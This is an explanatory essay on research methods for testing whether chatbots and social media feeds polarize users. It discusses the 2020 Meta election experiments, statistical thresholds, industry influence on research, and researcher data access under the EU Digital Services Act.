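Researchers can check whether a treatment was delivered properly by measuring something else that it should change. In France, political knowledge fell by 0.07 SD among people who left Facebook, and their well-being rose, as in earlier studies. Arceneaux and colleagues argue that this makes a badly administered treatment a less likely explanation for their null results. This is reasonable, but it probably takes a much smaller change in Facebook use to affect people's knowledge of last week's news than to affect their feelings about parties.

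Velez and colleagues have stronger evidence of this kind. Before the main experiment, they had 1,000 people on Prolific talk to a chatbot about either basic income or an unrelated topic. A single persuasive conversation moved opinions on basic income by 0.56 SD with DeepSeek and 0.82 SD with Claude, so a lack of persuasive ability is unlikely to explain the small effect in ordinary use.

When a treatment fails to reach people, the reason affects how to interpret a null result. If a browser extension stops working on half of participants' computers, the null result is uninformative. If the chatbot works as intended but people rarely talk to it about politics, the null result is informative about ordinary use, though it doesn't show what would happen if political conversations became common.

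### Choosing the smallest effect of interest

The smallest effect of interest is the size below which an effect wouldn't matter for a study's question. Researchers can't get this number from statistics, so they have to justify it by comparison with something else.

At the long-run US rate of 0.021 SD a year, an effect of 0.05 SD equals more than two years of growth in affective polarization. That rate is probably the best benchmark, but a short experiment could miss an effect that matches it. Suppose chatbots doubled the growth rate by adding another 0.021 SD a year, and their effect built up evenly. After sixteen weeks it would be 0.0065 SD (0.021 × 16 ÷ 52). Even with a good baseline survey, an experiment would need about 220,000 people to detect it. A four-month study can therefore rule out rapid polarization, but not a slow increase that would be very serious over a decade.

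Elections require an even smaller threshold, because a shift of less than a percentage point can decide a close one. In the hypothetical vote on basic income, covert persuasion shifted the result by 1 point, with a 95% interval from −1.6 to 3.7. With a standard error of 1.36 points, the study could reliably detect only shifts of about 3.8 points or more. Velez and colleagues rightly warn that effects of this size could matter in a close election. But votes can shift in one direction without the two sides becoming more polarized, so this threshold suits studies of persuasion better than studies of polarization.

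Researchers also compare their results with other media effects. The eight-week effect of 0.034 SD was about 0.05 points on a five-point scale, similar to the effect of campaign advertisements on how people rate candidates. Researchers usually call the advertising effect small, yet Allcott and colleagues cite an estimate that $1.6 billion was spent on digital advertising in the 2020 presidential campaign. An effect of this size is therefore ordinary for political media but can still be worth a lot to a campaign.

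Another approach is to ask how small a change people would notice. Arceneaux and colleagues cite research suggesting that 0.05 SD is about the smallest improvement in well-being that people can feel. That standard makes sense for well-being, but a society can become more hostile without any of its members noticing a change in themselves.

A threshold of 0.04 SD, or about two years of growth, would be defensible for an experiment lasting several months. Others may prefer a different number, so researchers should always publish the interval as well.

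### The possible effect on Trump's vote

The more outcomes a study tests, the more likely it is that at least one will look significant by chance. The 2020 deactivation study had eight main outcomes for each of two platforms. If deactivation had no effect on any of them, and the 16 tests were independent, the chance of at least one result with a p-value below 0.05 would be 56% (1 − 0.95¹⁶).

Allcott and colleagues required a q-value below 0.05. A q-value estimates what share of results at least this strong are false positives. Leaving Facebook lowered Trump's net vote by an estimated 2.6 points, with a 95% interval from 0.5 to 4.6. The p-value was 0.015, but the q-value was 0.076, so the result missed the threshold.

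Net vote is scored as +1 for a Trump vote, −1 for a Biden vote and 0 for anything else. The 2.6-point difference would arise if 13 in every 1,000 participants switched from Trump to Biden. It corresponds to 1.16 points of the two-party vote, which could decide a close election if the effect were the same in the wider population.

There are good reasons to take the estimate seriously. About 20% of the comparison group voted differently from how they had said they would, so some votes were open to change. Several related estimates, including Trump's favourability and votes for Republicans in state elections, were in the same direction, although none was significant. The estimate also held up in the worst-case calculation for dropout.

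If leaving Facebook turned people against Trump, their opinion of him should have fallen noticeably, but it fell by only 0.013 SD. In the comparison group, a difference of 1 SD in Trump's favourability went with a difference of 60 points in net vote, so this fall predicts a drop of only 0.8 points. Even the largest fall within the confidence interval predicts a drop of only 1.8 points. Leaving Instagram had no significant effect on the vote either.

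An effect of around 1 point seems to fit the evidence better than 2.6 or zero, but only another study could settle it. This study doesn't prove that Facebook helped Trump or that it made no difference.

Correcting for many tests makes real effects easier to miss. Researchers studying chatbots can avoid most of the problem by naming one main measure of polarization in advance.

### Opposite effects that cancel out

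Suppose a chatbot widens the thermometer gap by 2 points for half of its users and narrows it by 2 points for the other half:

average effect = 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−2) = 0

The average correctly shows that users as a whole are no more polarized, but it hides harm to half of them.

Political knowledge showed a similar pattern in 2020 among people who left Facebook. Their score on the overall index fell by 0.033 SD, which was not statistically significant. But their knowledge of recent news fell by 0.098 SD, almost a fifth of the difference between people with and without a college degree, and their ability to tell true statements from misinformation may have improved by 0.042 SD.

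Issue polarization rose among strong Democrats who left Facebook and fell, though not significantly, among strong Republicans. Allcott and colleagues suggest that both groups may have moved towards Democratic positions. That would take Democrats further from the Republican average and bring Republicans closer to the Democratic one, leaving the gap about the same. The null result for polarization would then be correct, but it would not show that people's opinions had changed.

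Opposite effects in different subgroups are hard to detect because subgroup comparisons are imprecise. In the basic income experiment, the effect was 0.060 SD among people who trusted the platform and 0.021 SD among those who didn't. The difference wasn't significant, but its p-value of 0.38 implies that the test could reliably detect only differences of about 0.12 SD or more. Testing many subgroups also produces false positives. Nyhan and colleagues estimated 272 subgroup effects, of which about 14 would be significant by chance without a correction for multiple tests. After they applied one, none was significant. This makes large opposite effects unlikely, but small ones could still exist.

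An average can also hide a serious effect on a few people. *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) reports that 6.3% of YouTube users accounted for about 80% of exposure to extremist channels, and recommends studying such people directly. If a chatbot moved 1% of its users by one standard deviation (SD) and had no effect on the rest, the average effect would be 0.01 SD. Even with a good baseline survey, detecting that effect would take about 94,000 randomly chosen users.

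### The argument over Meta's null results

When the first papers from the 2020 Facebook and Instagram project appeared in July 2023, people disagreed about what the null results meant. Clegg (2023), Meta's president of global affairs, wrote in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* that there was "little evidence that key features of Meta's platforms alone cause harmful 'affective' polarization".

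Talia Stroud, who led the academic team with Joshua Tucker, said this was "not the statement we would make", according to Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn't) shape our political views*. She and Tucker pointed out that the papers gave reasons why limited changes late in a campaign might not affect people's politics. According to Fortune, Stroud also told reporters that algorithms strongly influence what people experience on the platforms.

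Just Security's *The Meta Studies* objects to the word "alone", because no serious critic thinks Meta is the only cause of polarization. Clegg repeated the claim in a later book, and Tech Policy Press made the same objection. But "alone" could also mean that each feature, changed by itself, had no detectable effect. That is close to what the experiments found, if the claim is limited to three months in 2020. Clegg didn't state that limit, and many readers would have taken his sentence as a judgment of the platforms as a whole.

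The title of the paper by Nyhan and colleagues, which describes like-minded sources as "prevalent but not polarizing", claims more than the experiment showed. The experiment tested only a three-month reduction in posts from such sources, so it couldn't show that the posts had never polarized anyone.

Others erred in the opposite direction. *Science* published three of the papers under the headline "Wired to Split", and both Meta and outside researchers asked it to add a question mark. Platformer reports that a member of the journal's staff told Meta that its algorithms "are an important part of what is keeping people divided". One of the papers did find that liberals and conservatives saw very different political news on Facebook, but the experiments found no effect on how divided people were. *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'*, a commentary on the papers, also argues that they don't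 support the headline.

Press headlines went further still. Just Security cites Politico's "New studies: Facebook doesn't make people more partisan" as an overstatement. The studies had tested particular changes to the feed, not Facebook as a whole. In the later experiment on X, hostile posts changed people's feelings, so a null result for one change to a feed shouldn't be extended to every other change.

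Critics of Meta can also dismiss the null results too easily. Just Security suggests that people's attitudes were already fixed by the autumn of 2020. That is plausible, but it could explain away almost any null result from an election campaign. The experiments do count against one theory, that like-minded posts keep people polarized and seeing fewer of them would quickly reduce polarization. Anyone who thinks attitudes were already fixed should say what evidence would show otherwise, such as an experiment with new users or on a new issue.

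The argument resumed in 2024, after Bagchi and colleagues pointed out that Meta had made emergency changes to the comparison feed. The editor in chief of *Science* decided that the paper on chronological feeds needed no correction but that readers should know about the concerns, according to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

Budak and colleagues, who include two researchers from the like-minded experiment, think commentators have greatly exaggerated the evidence that social media causes polarization. But they also write that the null results don't show that algorithms have no effect, and that the question of social media's total effect on society is probably unanswerable.

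### How to word a chatbot null

Suppose researchers run the sixteen-week experiment on people who already discuss politics with chatbots, and set a threshold of 0.05 SD in advance. The thermometer gap ends up 0.01 SD wider with the agreeing chatbot than with the neutral one, with a standard error of 0.018 and a 90% interval from −0.02 to 0.04.

| Wording | Justified? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
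| "We found no significant difference in feelings about the parties." | Yes, but incomplete | It leaves out which effects the study could rule out |
| "Among these users, sixteen weeks of agreement changed the gap by less than 0.05 SD compared with a neutral chatbot." | Yes | The whole interval lies within the threshold |
| "Agreement from chatbots doesn't polarize people." | No | An effect of 0.04 SD, or two years of growth, is still possible, and longer use could have a larger one |
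| "Chatbots don't polarize people." | No | Both groups used a chatbot |
| "Nobody became more hostile because of the chatbot." | No | Opposite effects could have cancelled out |
| "Chatbots aren't polarizing the country." | No | The study didn't measure effects on non-users, the media or politicians |

If the logs showed that people had only one or two political conversations each, even the second statement would need a qualification. The study would have measured the effect of having an agreeable chatbot available, which is little evidence about the effect of hearing it agree with one's politics every day.

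## Who controls the data and the experiment

The most realistic place to test a chatbot's political effects is inside the company's own product, so the company under study would control much of the evidence. Researchers can survey people about politics without its permission, but only the company has complete versions of the following:

- usage records, which show who used the chatbot, how often and with which settings
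- conversations, which show what the chatbot told each person
- a version history, which shows which model and hidden instructions produced each answer
- the power to randomize, which lets it give different versions to different people on every device

Technology companies routinely run A/B tests, in which they give two versions of a feature to randomly chosen users and compare what the users do. A company that runs these tests already has most of the tools for a polarization experiment, but outsiders have no right to use those tools and no way to check the results.

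### The 2020 partnership with Meta

The closest precedent is the set of Facebook and Instagram experiments around the 2020 US election. Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker led the academic team. The founders of Social Science One, which arranges partnerships between companies and academics, recommended them to Meta, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts To Understand How Facebook and Instagram*. Stroud and Tucker recruited 15 more researchers from Social Science One's members.

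Michael Wagner, a professor of journalism, observed the project as its independent rapporteur. He sat in on 350 online meetings and did 41 interviews. He described the arrangement to Hendrix (2023) in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*.

| Question | Arrangement |
| --- | --- |
| Who paid? | Meta paid for the research, but the academics took no money from it |
| Who chose the experiments? | Academics and Meta staff designed them together, but Meta ruled out ideas that needed new engineering |
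| Who handled the raw data? | Only Meta staff; the academics checked code and watched analyses on shared screens |
| Who set the order of the papers? | Both sides agreed on it, with guidance from Meta |
| Who decided what the papers said? | The academic lead authors |
| Who had a veto? | Meta, on privacy and legal grounds |

Academics who work with social media companies often become temporary employees, which gives them access to the raw data. This team declined to become Meta employees because they wanted to avoid any financial tie, which made it harder for them to see the data.

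The academics also depended on Meta's staff to tell them what data existed. One team asked for data on who follows whom, and Meta refused. After *Science* accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher said the team could have used network data, because another paper in the project was using some. Wagner couldn't tell whether Meta had held something back or the two sides had misunderstood each other. Former employees told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer questions truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer information.

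Meta's staff expected the feed experiments to show the smallest effects and recommended finishing them first. This may have been only because experiments are quicker to analyse than the project's other data, but either way, the first headlines were about null results.

Wagner judged the research rigorous and trustworthy but didn't think future collaborations should copy the arrangement. Wagner called it "independence by permission" and, in a commentary quoted by Times Higher Education, wrote that this "is not independent at all".

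The researchers have a good defence. Nyhan and colleagues explain that the team registered its analyses in advance, the lead authors had the final say over each paper, and Meta publicly agreed not to require approval before publication. Clegg wrote that the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence". When Meta wanted to release Clegg's statement before the papers came out, Stroud and Tucker objected and Meta waited. Tucker told Times Higher Education that the findings showed the value of platforms sharing data. Wagner agrees that the academics couldn't have done this research without Meta.

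This defence is convincing about how the academics wrote their papers, but Wagner's main concern is what they could study. Researchers who fully control a paper's wording may still be unable to test a new kind of feed, or to learn that the company has changed the comparison feed, as Meta did in 2020.

### Evidence of industry influence

Meta's partnership was public. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, looked for less visible ties in 295 articles from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They counted an article as tied to industry if, within the three to five years that the journals' disclosure rules cover, any author had worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, received money from them or collaborated with their staff. By this definition, 49% of the articles had ties, but readers could have learned of a tie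 from the article itself in only 20% of cases. Of the 227 articles that declared no competing interests, 42% had ties.

About a third of the academic editors who handled these articles also had ties, as did 30% of the 82 reviewers whose names were public. If anonymous reviewers resemble the named ones, about 80% of the articles had a tie through an author, an editor or a reviewer.

These figures measure how common contact with industry is, but they don't show that it changed any results. The definition is broad enough to include someone who once wrote a paper with a Google engineer. Ties were more common in research on why users share misinformation than in research on how platforms work. That could mean companies steer attention towards users and away from their products, or that they fund experts on a problem they want to solve.

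The evidence that sponsorship affects results comes mainly from other industries. *Addressing social media platforms' influence on academic research* (Heiss and Freiling, 2026) cites a review of studies on sugary drinks. Most industry-funded studies in the review found no effect on overweight or diabetes, while nearly all independent ones found a link.

A company can skew the evidence without anyone cheating, by funding researchers whose honest methods tend to produce results it likes. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) call this "industrial selection" in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*. For example, a chatbot company that wanted reassuring results could fund only two-week deactivation experiments. Even if each experiment were excellent, they would all miss any effect that takes longer than two weeks to reverse.

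The same paper points out that researchers have held benefits and harms to different standards. In a study of Facebook's benefits for well-being, Meta's researchers accepted p-values below 0.1. The possible effect on Trump's vote in the 2020 deactivation study would have met that standard, but it wasn't significant after the study's correction for multiple tests. The correction was reasonable, but it would be fairer to agree on one standard for benefits and harms before anyone sees the data.

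Data from a company can also be wrong by accident. Academics working with Social Science One waited almost two years for Facebook data. They had produced several papers before anyone discovered that the dataset lacked nearly half of the users with identified political preferences. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues found no indication that this was deliberate, but outsiders had nothing to check the data against.

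### Getting data without a partnership

Browser extensions, such as the one CITP used to audit ChatGPT's memory, capture the product people actually use, but usually miss activity on phones and can't reveal the chatbot's hidden instructions. Companies can also shut such projects down. In July 2021, Facebook removed the accounts of misinformation researchers who were collecting political advertisements without its permission, according to *The Social Media Industry as a Commercial Determinant of Health*.

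Many chatbots let users download their chat history, which they can then donate to researchers. These chats can include information about people who haven't agreed to take part in a study, because users paste in colleagues' emails and describe quarrels with their partners. Masiello (2025) is therefore only partly right to argue, in *We Need a New Kind of Research for the AI Generation*, that donation makes chatbots easier to study than social media. He reasons that a feed contains other people's posts but a chat involves only its user. Masiello's consulting firm works for chatbot companies.

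Donated histories cover phones as well as computers, and can show how a chatbot responded to someone long before the study began. But people can delete chats before donating, and those with the most extreme or embarrassing conversations may be the least willing to donate. A history also can't show what its owner would have believed without the chatbot, so researchers would still need to combine histories with an experiment, for example by collecting them from people randomly assigned to different chatbot settings.

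Researchers can also build their own chatbot, as Velez and colleagues did. Masiello notes that this is much easier than building a social network, which is useless unless participants' friends join too. Experiments with a custom chatbot can show how instructing it to behave a certain way affects people, but not how often ChatGPT or Gemini behaves that way. If researchers rent the underlying model from a company, the company can change or withdraw it.

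Public datasets of real conversations let anyone check an analysis. One, WildChat, has about a million conversations from people who got free use of ChatGPT's models in return for sharing their chats. Researchers can use it to study how people phrase political questions, and can put the same questions to newer models. But its users knew they were sharing their chats, and the dataset doesn't include surveys of their political views before and after the conversations.

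Companies can also publish summaries of their users' conversations. Anthropic has a language model sort Claude conversations by subject and releases only the totals, so outsiders never read a chat. These totals cover far more people than a donation project could. However, the company chooses the categories, which strongly affect how many conversations count as political. Researchers also can't use totals to link what a chatbot told someone to a change in that person's views. Summaries would be more useful if outsiders could submit their own categories and an auditor could check how a sample of conversations was sorted.

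In meetings with platforms, Pierri, Araujo and colleagues learned that some would like to test researchers' hypotheses themselves (*Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act*, 2025). That would protect users' privacy, but researchers would have to trust the company's data, analysis and results.

| Route | What it can reveal | What it misses | Can outsiders randomize? |
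| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Browser extension | Real conversations on computers | Most phone use, hidden instructions | Yes |
| Donated chat histories | Past conversations on all devices | Chats people deleted or kept back | Only if combined with an experiment |
| Researchers' own chatbot | Every conversation and instruction | How commercial products behave | Yes |
| Public datasets | How some people phrase questions | Changes in users' political views | No |
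| Company summaries | Totals for a whole product | Individual users, sorting errors | No |
| Access under EU law | Records the company holds | Anything the company didn't record | No |

### Access required by law

Companies can withdraw access that they grant voluntarily. Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool many researchers relied on, and X told some academics to delete their data or pay $42,000 a month, according to Bak-Coleman and colleagues.

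The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives researchers a legal right to some data from large online services. It applies to online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated. Article 40 provides two kinds of access, according to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025). Researchers who are independent of commercial interests and can protect personal data may collect whatever is publicly visible on the service. To get non-public data, they must also belong to a research organization, pass a vetting process and publish their results free of charge.

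Either way, the research must concern "systemic risks" in the EU, which include negative effects on civic discourse and elections. A study of polarization among Germans would therefore probably qualify, but one among Americans would not.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025), which took effect that October, sets out the detailed rules for non-public data. Researchers apply to a national regulator, which has 80 working days to decide whether to send the company a formal request. The company can object that it doesn't have the data or that sharing it would create a serious vulnerability. Commercial interests alone don't justify automatic refusal. If the regulator rejects the objection, the company can ask for mediation, which can take another 65 working days but doesn't bind the regulator. The two stages could therefore take about seven months, plus the time the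 regulator needs to consider the objection.

The regulation's examples of data that researchers can request are promising for chatbot studies. They include what individual users saw, the data behind personalized recommendations, the results of A/B tests and logs of changes to moderation systems. But the regulation covers only data that companies already hold. It doesn't let a regulator order a new experiment, and a company's own tests are unlikely to record how users feel about political parties.

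Researchers could partly get around this with a standing panel of chatbot users who answer political surveys and agree to share their records. If the company happened to test a more agreeable model, researchers could request its records of which panel members got which version and compare their survey answers. The difficulty is that a test covering 1% of users would include only about 100 members of a 10,000-person panel.

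#### Which chatbots are covered

The European Commission designated ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act on August 31, 2026, but the additional obligations, including data access, don't apply until January 2027. *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) describes ChatGPT as a "hybrid service" that counts as a search engine because it can search the web. OpenAI had reported 159 million monthly users in the EU, more than three times the threshold for designation, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (2026). As of early December 2026, ChatGPT appears to be the only chatbot the Commission has designated in its own right.

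It isn't clear whether researchers will be able to request ChatGPT chats that don't involve a web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, write that the obligations under the Digital Services Act (DSA) cover the search function. They think there is a case for treating the chat function as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would also have to assess. Chats without a search matter for polarization research because a chatbot can agree with someone's politics without looking anything up. Researchers' right to publicly visible data won't help much, since most chats are private.

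Researchers can also use the DSA to study AI features inside services that the EU has designated. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch is using vetted access to investigate whether the AI summaries in Google's search results take visitors away from news sites. Researchers may be able to study Grok's replies on X for the same reason. They can't use the DSA to study Claude or the separate Gemini app unless the Commission designates them.

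Companies may not comply fully even when the law applies. The Commission has preliminarily found that X, Meta and TikTok failed to give researchers adequate access to public data. Heiss and Freiling report that many platforms have rejected or delayed applications without a clear explanation. Pierri and colleagues point out that poorly funded researchers often can't afford the long application for data without first winning a grant, which often requires data.

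In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets ministers write regulations that would require online services to give researchers information about online safety, but researchers get no access under the Act until ministers do so. Studies of illegal content or harm to children fit the description "online safety research" better than studies of polarization do.

### Private chats and changing models

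Chat logs are more sensitive than most social media data. People tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and doubts that they wouldn't post on social media. Removing names doesn't make a log anonymous, because a few chats that mention someone's job, town and diagnosis may be enough to identify them. A log can also reveal political opinions that the user hides from family or an employer. Researchers therefore can't simply publish chat logs for others to check.

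Researchers can't look up what a chatbot said the way they can look up a viral post. Thousands of people see the same post, but a chatbot writes a new answer each time, and that answer may exist only in one person's account. Even a saved answer doesn't show whether the chatbot usually responds that way. To find out, researchers have to ask the same model the same question repeatedly. If 30 of 100 answers favour one party, the true rate is probably between 21% and 39%.

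That is possible only while the model still exists. Companies replace models and rewrite hidden instructions, often without telling users. A study that reports only that participants "used ChatGPT" may be impossible to repeat a year later, even with every chat saved. For each answer, a useful version log would record:

- the exact model and the hidden instructions
- whether memory and web search were on, and what they added to the conversation
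- any filters or settings that affected the answer
- whether the user was in one of the company's own tests

Researchers also need archived models, because a log identifies the model but can't produce new answers. With an archived model, they could rerun a saved conversation without the cues to the user's politics and compare the answers. A company could allow this without releasing the model by keeping old versions running on its own computers and letting approved researchers send them questions. Anyone can archive an open-weight model, one whose files are free to download, so experiments on such models are easier to repeat.

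In *What did we learn about political communication from the Meta2020 partnership?*, Munger argues that social media platforms change too quickly for anyone to replicate the 2020 experiments. Nobody can recreate Facebook as it was in October 2020, because that would require the same users writing the same posts. Chatbot experiments could be easier to replicate, because a company can store a chatbot's model, instructions and saved memories. The news the chatbot finds on the web will have changed, but researchers can save those pages too.

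### A workable arrangement

If a company agreed to host the sixteen-week experiment comparing agreeing, neutral and challenging chatbots, academics would register their main hypothesis, their measure of polarization and the smallest effect of interest before it began. The company would also list any internal tests it had already run on the same question, because otherwise it could agree only to experiments whose results it expected to like. Heiss and Freiling suggest that independent agencies could collect money from platforms and decide which research to fund, so the company could pay for the study without choosing who runs it.

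An outside statistician would control the random assignment. The company would first submit a final list of participants, identified only by code numbers. The statistician would divide them into groups using a random number drawn in public, so that nobody could steer particular people into a group. The company would deliver the three versions, and the researchers would check them with test accounts hidden among the participants. If a test account in the agreeing group got the same kind of answers as one in the neutral group, the experiment would not be running as planned.

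A separate survey firm would ask participants about politics, so the company would never see their answers. Researchers would link those answers to the chats in a secure data room, a computer system where they can analyse records but not copy them. Staff would check every table before it left the room to make sure it didn't identify anyone. The EU regulation requires the operators of such systems to log access and provide enough computing power for the research. A third party should run the room, because the company could otherwise watch what the researchers were looking for.

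The company would have no veto over the design, the analysis or publication. It could have 30 days to point out a threat to privacy or security, but an independent arbitrator would decide whether to remove anything. An ethics committee, not the company, would judge whether a version of the chatbot was too harmful to test.

Companies can't freeze a product for sixteen weeks, because they may have to fix a dangerous flaw. They should apply any such fix to every group at the same time and record it in the version log. The researchers would publish the log with their results, after removing details that would help attackers. Outsiders could then see whether the comparison group's chatbot changed during the study.

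A company could still refuse to take part, and the DSA can't make it run an experiment. Researchers could instead pay people to change their chatbot settings and ask them to donate their chat histories. Researchers could also request OpenAI's records of which version of ChatGPT each participant in the EU received.
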